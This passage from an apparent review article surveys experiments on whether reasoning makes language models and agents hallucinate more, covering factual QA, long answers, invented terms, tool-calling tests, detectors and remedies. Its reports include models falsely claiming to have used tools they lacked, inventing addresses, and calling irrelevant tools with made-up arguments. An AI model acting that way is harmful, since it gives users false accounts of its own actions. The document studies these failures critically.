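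*AgentSpec* (2026) combined different reasoning, memory and reflection components in agents that act in a simulated environment. Adding Reflexion to ReAct raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 0.2 to 0.4 but left Qwen3.5-27B's at 0.1. All the rates are multiples of 0.1, which may mean that each combination was tested on ten tasks. If so, GPT-5 mini's gain amounts to two tasks. More structure can also lower performance. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), an agent that had to follow a plan fixed in advance scored 11.8% with a Llama model, less than an agent that wrote no thoughts.

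Even careful comparisons can change more than the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tests agents on a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, gives its ReAct baseline a web browser but gives the other two scaffolds a search tool and a text editor. Any difference between ReAct and the others could come from the tools, as it apparently did in Barkley and van der Merwe's TriviaQA test.

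These newer experiments measure completed tasks or correct answers, so they can't show whether a loop makes a strong model hallucinate less. The most relevant recent result is still from Chandradevan and colleagues, who left each model and its loop unchanged but had the search tool report when it had found nothing reliable. That change alone greatly reduced wrong answers in three models.

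## Experiments on reasoning and factual errors without tools

Without a search tool, a model has to answer from memory, so experiments can isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning might help the model recall a fact, or lead it to abandon a correct answer. Results so far vary considerably with the model's training and the length of its answers.

### One model with thinking on and off

The cleanest test leaves the model's weights alone. Models in the Qwen3 family have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning first, and a direct mode, in which the prompt supplies an empty block of reasoning and the model answers at once. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran both modes on TriviaQA. (This is not the team behind self-consistency.) Three of the five model sizes they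 tested are enough to show the pattern, with every figure a share of all the questions:

| Qwen3 model | Right in direct mode | Wrong answers that thinking corrected | Right answers that thinking spoiled | Right in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 31.6% |
| 8B | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| 32B | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 65.1% |

Thinking raised the score at every model size, but it also led to wrong answers on some questions that the model had answered correctly in direct mode. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia in direct mode, but in thinking mode it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

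Some of these changes are probably due to chance rather than reasoning. Word choice is partly random in both modes, so even two direct answers to the same question can differ. The net gain, about four points for the 8B and 32B models, is the more reliable figure.

The table also shows roughly when thinking helps. With thinking, the 8B model corrected 25% of its wrong answers but made 14% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, thinking would lower the score on any question set where the model's direct answers were already more than about 63% correct. The rates may well be better on easier questions, as they are for the 32B model, which corrected 26% of its wrong answers and made 10% of its right ones wrong.

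### Three training routes

Most studies compare a reasoning model with a separate model that answers directly, so the two differ in training as well as in reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind ReAct) makes 12 comparisons of this general kind and groups them by how the models were trained.

In the full route, developers first train the model to imitate examples of long reasoning, which is called a cold start. They then apply reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. Some developers skip the imitation and use reinforcement learning alone. Others only train the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, which is known as distillation.

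The test sets were TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the arrow, for the direct-answering counterpart and then the reasoning model:

| Route | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
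| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models from the full route improved on both sets. The three models trained by reinforcement learning alone all got worse on TriviaQA. All five distilled models had a lower average over the two sets, though Qwen3-14B's dropped by only 0.4 points.

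The evidence that the full route protects a model's factual accuracy is weak. Yao and colleagues tested models that other developers had already trained, and Yu and colleagues point out that the data, rewards and training methods all vary together. For Qwen3-32B, one of the four successes, the comparison was between the same model with thinking switched on and off, so it can't show the effect of training. The closest to a controlled comparison starts from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 64.1 on TriviaQA. Distillation lowered the score to 63.0, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 58.5. The study included no model trained from Qwen2.5-32B with both methods.

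### Repetition, mismatched answers and lost calibration

Yao and colleagues examined the wrong answers to find their causes and described two behaviours. In one, called flaw repetition, the model returns to the same faulty idea in slightly different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero wrote variations of "Life is a game of fear" and never answered.

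A think–answer mismatch occurs when a model's final answer differs from the one its reasoning reached. For example, a distilled model had to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers. Its reasoning settled, without much confidence, on Freddie Keppard, but it answered Fred Hager. The study gives Keppard as the reference answer, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band, so both names were wrong.

On TriviaQA, a judge model found flaw repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and a mismatch in 4.3%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which went through both stages, the figures were 5.8% and 1.0%. Both behaviours are more common in DeepMath-Zero, the weaker model, but they would account for only about 12 of the 20 points it lost even if every affected question would otherwise have been right. A run that repeats itself until it hits the limit gives the user no false answer, so it is a failure but not necessarily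 a hallucination.

The study also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a calibrated model gives the same answer eight times out of ten, that answer is right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two percentages:

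ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where b is a band of similar confidence and n_b is the number of answers in it. The error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for the distilled Qwen3-14B. This matters for self-consistency and similar methods, because agreement between samples becomes a poorer guide to the truth.

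Yao and colleagues also argue that these models lose internal information about their own uncertainty. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right, and reported that the probe's accuracy fell to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. But reversing the predictions of a yes/no classifier with that accuracy would make it right 84.5% of the time, so the figure wouldn't show that the information was lost. Nine of the ten published probe figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the table. The measured loss of calibration doesn't depend on the probe.

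### Right, wrong and unanswered

All these scores count only right answers, so R1 could have given both more right and more wrong answers than V3 just by abstaining less.

OpenAI (2025) reported the two separately in the system card, a safety report, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. One of the tests was PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. The last column assumes that both published rates are shares of all the questions:

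| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The newer o3 was wrong twice as often as o1. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims, so it makes more accurate ones and more false ones. On these figures, the share of questions answered was 29 percentage points higher for o3 than for o1, with 12 points more right and 17 points more wrong. On accuracy alone, o3 scores higher, but if each error subtracts a point, o1 leads by 31 to 26.

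This result can't show that reasoning causes hallucination, though people often cite it as evidence, because o1 and o3 are both reasoning models. The difference between them was also much smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 answered 44% of questions wrong and o3 51%. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that PersonQA is internal to OpenAI, which has apparently published no further details about it, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

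For the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SimpleQA without web access in its section on hallucinations:

| Model | Long reasoning first? | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 22% | 26% | 52% |

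Here the full-size reasoning models were wrong somewhat less often than the direct ones. Accuracy alone can be misleading. Of the two small models, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Small gaps need caution because o3's error rate changed from 51% to 46% between the two system cards. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from the figures published at launch.

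### Why long answers give a different result

A long answer contains many claims, and the model chooses most of them itself. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested two reasoning models on six sets of prompts that call for detailed answers, such as "Tell me a bio of" a named person. A program called VeriScore split each answer into checkable claims and searched the web for evidence. Precision is the share of claims that it found support for:

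| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, direct | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ gave more supported claims than its counterpart but also, by a rough calculation, about twice as many unsupported ones. R1 gave fewer supported claims and more unsupported ones than V3, so longer, more detailed answers can't explain its errors. GPT-4o, judging the answers on helpfulness, still chose QwQ over its counterpart 68% of the time and R1 over V3 55% of the time.

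The same R1 beat V3 on SimpleQA, so the training route can't explain the contradiction. The tests measure different things. If a visitor asks Iris, the museum's assistant, for the elevation of the High Plains while its search is down, Iris can use all its reasoning to recall one range. If the visitor asks for an account of the region, Iris may make fifty claims, and it can't reason as much about each one. It also has to decide which half-remembered details to leave out, and a model could easily be worse at that even if it is better at recall.

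Differences in how the tests score omissions add to this. A model loses nothing by guessing on SimpleQA, but every doubtful detail it includes in a long answer lowers its precision. Chen and colleagues suspect that training aimed at maths and code neglects factual accuracy. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

Later reasoning models did not all share the problem. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, shows that 24.2% of o3's claims in biographies were false, compared with 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's. These rates are not comparable with VeriScore's because OpenAI used o3 itself to look up and check the claims. They do show that a developer can greatly reduce errors in long answers without giving up reasoning.

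### Questions about things that do not exist

Another way to separate guessing from knowledge is to ask about something nobody could know. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of more than three billion documents. Any answer that treats one as real is a hallucination. Gemma 3 12B, for example, said the Delta Air train crash took place in North Tarrytown, New York.

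The table shows how often some of the models hallucinated about a sample of 1,060 invented terms:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where did it start?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 27% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning | 9% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 44% |

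GPT-OSS-20B almost never described invented terms as real, yet at low reasoning effort it gave a place of origin for 73% of them. So it could often detect that a term was doubtful, but it still answered questions worded as if the term were real.

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. The two open reasoning models hallucinated at higher rates than most of the models on questions that assume their subject exists, but Gemma 3 12B, which is not in their reasoning group, was worse than either. The study did not compare either reasoning model with a version of itself that answers directly, so something else in the training could be the cause. A high abstention rate can also reflect general caution, since the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

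Unfinished runs make the effect of the reasoning budget less certain than it appears in the table. Among runs that reached an answer, moving GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium reasoning lowered the hallucination rate for every kind of question. But at medium, only 25% of the runs on places of origin finished within the length limit. If all the unfinished runs had ended in a hallucination, the rate across all runs would be 86%, above the 73% for low reasoning. If none had, it would be 11%. Of the eight combinations that Jung and Gonen tested, only the meanings of invented terms had a lower rate at medium regardless of how the unfinished runs would have ended. So few runs finished at the high setting that Jung and Gonen did not report rates for it.

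Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had declined to treat the invented thing as real, and 17% contained false information about something related. Mistral 7B, for instance, said the Delta Air train crash was not widely known and then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

### Training for factual accuracy

If the usual rewards neglect facts, a developer can change the rewards. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before writing long answers. In its general form their reward was

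F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of claims, F is the number with support, and λ and μ are weights. The last term turned out to be necessary. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and continued with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. With rewards for precision and detail only, precision reached 74.5%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37% of the time.

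The main version of the training rewarded precision and relevance. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average number of unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8, while the number of supported claims increased. The experiment shows that a reasoning model need not be less precise than its non-reasoning counterpart, but it can't show how much the reasoning contributed, because the untrained model lacked both the new reward and the long reasoning.

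Wang and colleagues tackled short answers with a method called MARGO, which uses direct answers as a yardstick for reasoning. Reinforcement learning of this type samples several runs on one question, and makes a run more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Normally every run in the group involves thinking. MARGO uses six thinking runs and two direct ones. Leaving out some scaling, the advantage of a thinking run with reward R is

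R − μ_T + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N)

where μ_T and μ_N are the average rewards for thinking and direct runs, and α is the share of thinking runs, here 0.75.

A right answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1. Suppose that, on the Christmas Island question, both direct runs and three of the six thinking runs are right. If the average covers only the thinking runs, a right thinking run has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has −1. Including the direct runs lowers these to 0.75 and −1.25. The difference is bigger when all six thinking runs are wrong. Ordinary training then gives each of them an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the question, while MARGO gives each an advantage of −0.5.

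Average accuracy over six question sets rose modestly:

| Model | Thinking, no extra training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.6% | 27.9% | 29.6% |

Wang and colleagues selected training questions on which the two modes differed clearly in accuracy. When they trained the 4B model on random questions instead, the average gain disappeared. Scores on maths problems did not fall. But the reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so MARGO gives the model no reason to abstain when both modes fail.

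### Errors that are harder to detect

Many hallucination detectors look for signs that the model is uncertain, such as low probability for the words in its answer, disagreement between several samples, or low stated confidence. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step prompting weakens these signs even when it reduces errors.

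They began with multiple-choice questions, where the probability of each option is easy to read off. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, so low entropy means high confidence. AUROC, in this case, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50 would be no better than a coin toss. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the results were:

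| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 90.5 | 24.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chain of thought | 97.7 | 6.6 | 77.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, direct | 67.4 | 67.7 | 78.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chain of thought | 87.9 | 4.9 | 70.2 |

A likely reason is that the written steps nearly settle the answer before the model gives it. If Iris has just written that the High Plains reach a maximum of 9,000 feet, "9,000" becomes the obvious answer. Its high probability then shows that it fits the reasoning, but is little evidence that the reasoning is true.

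Cheng and colleagues looked at the questions that the distilled model still got wrong after reasoning. The model had tended to give its direct answers to these questions a low probability, but its confidence was high after reasoning. These results suggest that the chain of thought does more than fix the hesitant errors and leave the confident ones.

In wider tests by Cheng and colleagues, detectors that compare several samples held up better than those that rely on internal signals or the model's own assessment. The researchers left out detectors that check claims against outside sources, which should be less affected because they don't depend on the model's confidence.

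Chain-of-thought prompting can be worthwhile even if it makes errors harder to detect. In 1,000 questions like those from ARC-Challenge, Llama would give 95 wrong answers directly and 23 with a chain of thought. A detector would have to catch about three-quarters of the direct errors just to leave as few. The trade-off is less favourable on TriviaQA, where chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama's score from 79.4 to 81.6 when Cheng and colleagues matched the text of the answers, but lowered it from 85.6 to 85.2 when they compared meanings. With so little gain in accuracy, even slightly worse detection could let more false answers through.

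## Experiments on reasoning and invented tools

An agent can hallucinate by calling a tool it doesn't have. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning makes this more likely. In every comparison, the model that reasoned more also hallucinated more. The biggest increases were in small models, though, and another team that ran very similar tests found that thinking almost eliminated needless tool calls.

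### A test in which the right response is to decline

The benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools in areas such as transport, finance and healthcare. For each tool, ChatGPT wrote two requests that need it, and reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from memory. The agent never receives the tool it needs, so it cannot complete any of the tasks.

In the no-tool setting, the user asks the model to use a named tool that it does not have. When asked to use "get_restaurant_address" to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". When asked for reviews of another restaurant, the same model explained that it had no such tool and suggested looking on Google or Yelp. This response counts as correct.

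In the distractor setting, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the agent's only tool is irrelevant to the task. In one example, the user wants a vehicle to switch to the Highway 101 Express route, but the tool updates the calibration of the vehicle's sensors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that the calibration had to be up to date first, and called the tool with the made-up identifier "my_vehicle_id".

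DeepSeek-R1 graded the responses. Under its instructions, a response is a hallucination if it claims that the missing tool exists, calls or creates a tool, or simply answers the request. Explaining how to use the tool if the user has it is acceptable.

### Hallucination rates before and after reasoning

For the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on SynTool, a synthetic set of tasks that require several tool calls. They followed an existing method, ReCall, in which the model reasons, calls tools and earns a reward that depends only on the outcome. As the reward rose, the hallucination rate increased from 34.8% to 90.2% when the model had no tool and from 54.7% to 100% when it had an irrelevant one. The same training without the thinking step raised the no-tool rate to only 41.4%.

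They also trained the original model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools. Hallucination still rose in both settings as the model got better at maths. The maths-trained model placed the Blue Elephant at "123 S Street, Anytown". When asked to change the end date of a project timeline called TL_001, it had only a tool for changing vehicle routes, so it called that tool with TL_001 as the route name.

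Yin and colleagues checked whether training had made the model worse at following instructions in general, and concluded that this could not explain the rise in hallucination. But a general check could still miss a loss of the model's tendency to decline requests.

Their other comparisons used existing models. Each cell gives the hallucination rate for the model that reasons less, then for the one that reasons more:

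| Comparison | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking versions | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking versions | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
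| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2, Instruct and Thinking versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

All 14 rates rose, which is hard to attribute to chance, although several increases are small for a test with 296 requests. Qwen3-8B's rise from 36.2% to 56.8% is far too large to be chance, but chance alone could produce a rise about as large as Qwen3-32B's, from 46.6% to 50.7%.

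The effect also appears in large models, but it is much smaller. In the three largest pairs, which include models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, the rates rose by 2 to 9 points. The models in each of these pairs were also trained separately, so they differ in more than their use of reasoning. None of them is newer than 2025.

### Is reasoning the cause?

Yin and colleagues originally reported "a causal relationship" in their abstract. They have since revised the paper, and the current version, published in July 2026, describes the effect as "most closely associated with reasoning itself rather than RL [reinforcement learning] training in general". The abstract on the conference's website still has the older wording.

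The more cautious wording seems right. The gap between 90.2% and 41.4% is the best evidence that thinking itself matters, because both runs started from the same model and used the same tasks. However, the run with thinking also gained more reward. If a model hallucinates more as it gets better at tool tasks, that alone would give the less successful run a smaller rise. Yin and colleagues saved a copy of the thinking model every 100 steps, so it should be possible to compare the other run with an early copy that had earned only as much reward.

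*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) offers a different explanation, similar to Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing: maths training never rewards declining, and the habit of always answering carries over to requests that the model should decline. Every SynTool task also has a solution, so declining was never rewarded there either. Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench, a benchmark on which reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% across only two pairs of models.

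The 41.4% result is evidence that the reward isn't the whole explanation, since the run without thinking had the same reward. But the two could work together if thinking helps the model learn whatever the reward favours. Yu and colleagues propose testing the reward's effect more directly by training copies of one model under different rewards, with the same data and training budget, and repeating each run several times.

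Another difficulty is that all the tasks are impossible, so a model that always calls a tool scores 100% and one that always refuses scores 0%. The benchmark alone can't show whether a model has become worse at judging when it needs a tool or just readier to act. The wording also invites mistakes, because in the no-tool setting the user refers to a tool as if it existed, while the system prompt is just "You are a helpful assistant", with no mention that tools are missing. GPT-OSS-20B had similar trouble with questions that assumed an invented term was real.

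The grading may also count against thinking models. In one published example, the ReCall model responded to the Highway 101 request only with a thought that updating the calibration might help in choosing a route. The grader counted this as a hallucination, although the response contained no tool call. Unless the example is incomplete, the grader was judging thoughts as well as actions, so thinking models gave it more text to find fault with. Yin and colleagues read some of the verdicts and agreed with the vast majority, but they don't report the exact agreement rate.

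### Tests with the opposite result

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, also tested models with no tool or only an irrelevant one. (This is a different Yin.) They added requests for which the agent did have the right tool, so they could count missed calls as well as needless ones. For Qwen3-4B, with thinking switched off and then on, the results under three system prompts were:

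| System prompt | Needless calls | Missed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 29.7% → 0.7% | 17.3% → 19.1% |
| Guarded | 34.4% → 1.9% | 2.8% → 15.7% |
| Directive | 26.0% → 0.4% | 13.8% → 20.2% |

Here thinking made the model more reluctant to call tools, whether or not it needed them. Part of the conflict with *The Reasoning Trap* may come from how calls were counted. Ke and colleagues ignore the model's thoughts and count only calls that a program can recognise. The reply about Foodville describes a call without making one in a usable form, so it would probably not be counted. Thinking could therefore reduce actual calls while increasing false claims about them.

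But the two teams' figures for Qwen3-8B differ even with thinking off. Ke and colleagues found needless calls in 9.1% of cases with no tool and 1.1% of cases with an irrelevant one, while Yin and colleagues found hallucinations in 4.1% and 36.2%, respectively. The requests, prompts and counting rules all differ, so neither pair of numbers is a general rate for that model. Grading one set of runs by both methods would show how much the counting rules affect the results.

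*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes some missed tool calls. In one, thinking led an agent to do a computation in its reasoning and get it wrong, while the version without thinking correctly used a code tool. In another, the agent decided, without trying a search, that an online document was inaccessible.

Evidence for invented tools is limited on tasks that an agent can complete. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared two models that operate a computer and have extra tools available. The thinking model invented no tool names in 309 tasks, while the non-thinking model invented 97. All 97 came from two tasks, so they are closer to two incidents than to 97 separate ones. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% however much it reasoned, but this is only a hint about newer models because the test isn't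 about tools.

### Signs of tool errors inside the model

Yin and colleagues looked for a mechanism by comparing the maths-trained model's internal activations with the original's. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same set of prompts. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then record how similar each model's activations are for every pair of prompts, and

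CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how closely two such patterns correspond. A score of 1 means that they match and 0 that they are unrelated. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer for maths prompts but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool prompts. Yin and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the tool-related representations.

A low score shows that the representations changed, but not that they got worse. In the ReCall model, the scores for tool and maths prompts fell by about the same amount, to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the early layers. This model hallucinated in at least 90% of cases in both settings, so a high rate of tool hallucination doesn't require a disruption specific to tool prompts.

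Even if activations don't explain the errors, they may help to detect them. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network to recognise bad tool calls from the model's final layer. They used 2,411 calls per model, mostly to calculators of various kinds, and counted a call as a hallucination if its tool or arguments differed from the reference. The alternative was to run the agent three times and flag disagreements:

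| Model | Accuracy, from activations | Accuracy, from three runs | Bad calls caught, from activations | Bad calls caught, from three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 95% | 86% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 94% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 94% | 74% | 45% |

Reading activations takes much less compute because it needs no extra runs, but its accuracy is unimpressive. On Qwen, the three-run method missed 55% of the bad calls, raised almost no false alarms and was wrong 6% of the time, which implies that about 11% of the calls were bad. If both methods were tested on the same mix of calls, a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 89% of the time.

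Ke and colleagues report better detection across six models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their detector scored each prompt's risk before the model had written anything. In 91% to nearly 100% of pairs, it gave a higher score to the prompt that led to a needless tool call than to the one that didn't. One or two neurons were enough to detect missed calls, though randomly chosen sets of the same size worked almost as well. The test was easier than real use because it left out every prompt on which the model made the error only some of the time.

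### What the remedies cost

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to stop the ReCall model from inventing tools. One added a sentence to the prompt forbidding any tool "not explicitly provided". The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. In the better response, the model reported that a tool was missing, or used the right tool if it was available.

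| Version of the ReCall model | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction was unlikely to help in the distractor setting, because the irrelevant tool was explicitly provided. DPO worked better, but it reduced the reward by about a quarter and still left both rates well above the original model's. Yin and colleagues conclude that reliability and capability trade off against each other, a broad conclusion to draw from two remedies on one model.

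Ke and colleagues improved both. When their detector predicts a needless call, the system shifts the model's activations towards those typical of correct refusals. When it predicts a missed call, the system shifts them towards those typical of correct calls. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. Averaged over the six models, needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct use of needed tools rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Half of the gain in correct use came from Gemma-3-4B, which started at only 7.8%. The other five models gained about 8 points on average.

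### Remedies that move errors elsewhere

Such gains may disappear when the tools change. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five remedies, including the one from Ke and colleagues, on two models. In hallucination escape, a remedy reduces errors with the tool definitions its developers tuned it on, but increases errors with other definitions by enough to cancel the gain.

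They took about 1,000 requests and wrote six versions of the tool definitions for each, always including a tool that could do the job. The remedies were tuned only on the standard version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares the unmodified model, the remedy from Ke and colleagues, and EscapeGuard, a method that Qi and colleagues developed in response. The figures are hallucination rates, which include wrong arguments in the two rows with new parameter names:

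| Tool definitions | No remedy | Ke and colleagues | EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.7% | 15.8% | 7.5% |
| New tool name | 50.4% | 53.3% | 8.6% |
| New description | 31.5% | 32.9% | 8.1% |
| New parameter names | 46.1% | 45.6% | 29.5% |
| New name, description and parameter names | 59.6% | 62.2% | 25.4% |
| Similar-looking tools added | 38.0% | 40.1% | 24.3% |
| Average | 41.4% | 41.7% | 17.2% |

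Replacing the tool with an equivalent under another name more than doubled the error rate, even when no remedy was applied. If the museum renamed Iris's search tool "find_article", Iris might keep calling "search", which would no longer exist. Stronger models have the same weakness: in four recent ones, the error rates were 3.9% to 8.6% with standard tools and 19.6% to 31.4% with renamed ones.

The five remedies lowered errors by an average of 8.0 points with the standard tool definitions. Qi and colleagues compare this with a rise of 13.5 points across the other versions, but that figure is a total over five versions, or an average of 2.7 points each. If all six versions are equally common, the remedies slightly increase errors overall. By the same figures, they would still reduce errors for a developer whose agent uses the standard definitions more than about a quarter of the time.

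Qi and colleagues trace the problem to preferences that models acquire in training. They removed the list of tools and had each model propose one ten times per request. On average, the tool proposed most often, the model's favourite, made up 61% to 78% of the proposals. Errors stayed low when the real tool matched the favourite, but otherwise rose with the strength of the preference. All five remedies strengthened these preferences, and those that strengthened them most also raised average errors most. For one steering method, removing the part of the adjustment that matched the preference stopped the escape and kept most of the benefit, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation.

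EscapeGuard tries to make the model pay more attention to the definitions it has been given. A detector estimates the probability P that the model's preference conflicts with them. If P is above 0.6, the method adds

1.8 × (P − 0.6) / 0.4

to the attention scores for the tools' names and descriptions. At P = 0.8 this comes to 0.9, which makes their weight about 2.5 times as large relative to the rest of the prompt. Once the model has chosen a tool, the extra attention goes to that tool's parameter definitions.

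The comparison somewhat favors EscapeGuard, because its detector was trained on examples with renamed tools and rewritten descriptions, while the five remedies were given only standard ones. RoTTuning is a fairer comparison because it also trains on altered tools. It lowered Llama's average by 5.6 points but raised errors with new descriptions and with similar-looking tools. EscapeGuard lowered the average by 24.2 points and reduced errors in every version. Its gains were smaller on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, at 11.6 and 10.1 points, while the method from Ke and colleagues increased both models' errors.

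## Tests of persona hallucination

An agent can call the right tool, read the page correctly and still give a false account of what it is or what it did. For example, Iris, a museum's assistant, would contradict its profile by claiming to be a retired geologist. If it said the museum named it after the founder's daughter, it would be inventing a detail, even if the claim were true, because nothing in its profile supports it. A third kind of failure would be to misreport its own searches.

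Whether an invented detail counts as an error depends on the agent's role. On a help desk it does, because visitors will take it as fact. But persona agents that stand in for survey respondents or patients have to make things up. *Know Thyself* (Bhat, Shukla and Karande, 2025) used profiles such as that of Akira Nakamura, an 18-year-old student in Tokyo who likes programming and games. The profile doesn't specify which features of games annoy Akira, but answering "I don't know" to a survey question about them would be useless. In a role like this, an invented detail is an error only if it conflicts with the profile, the character's earlier statements, or facts about the real world.

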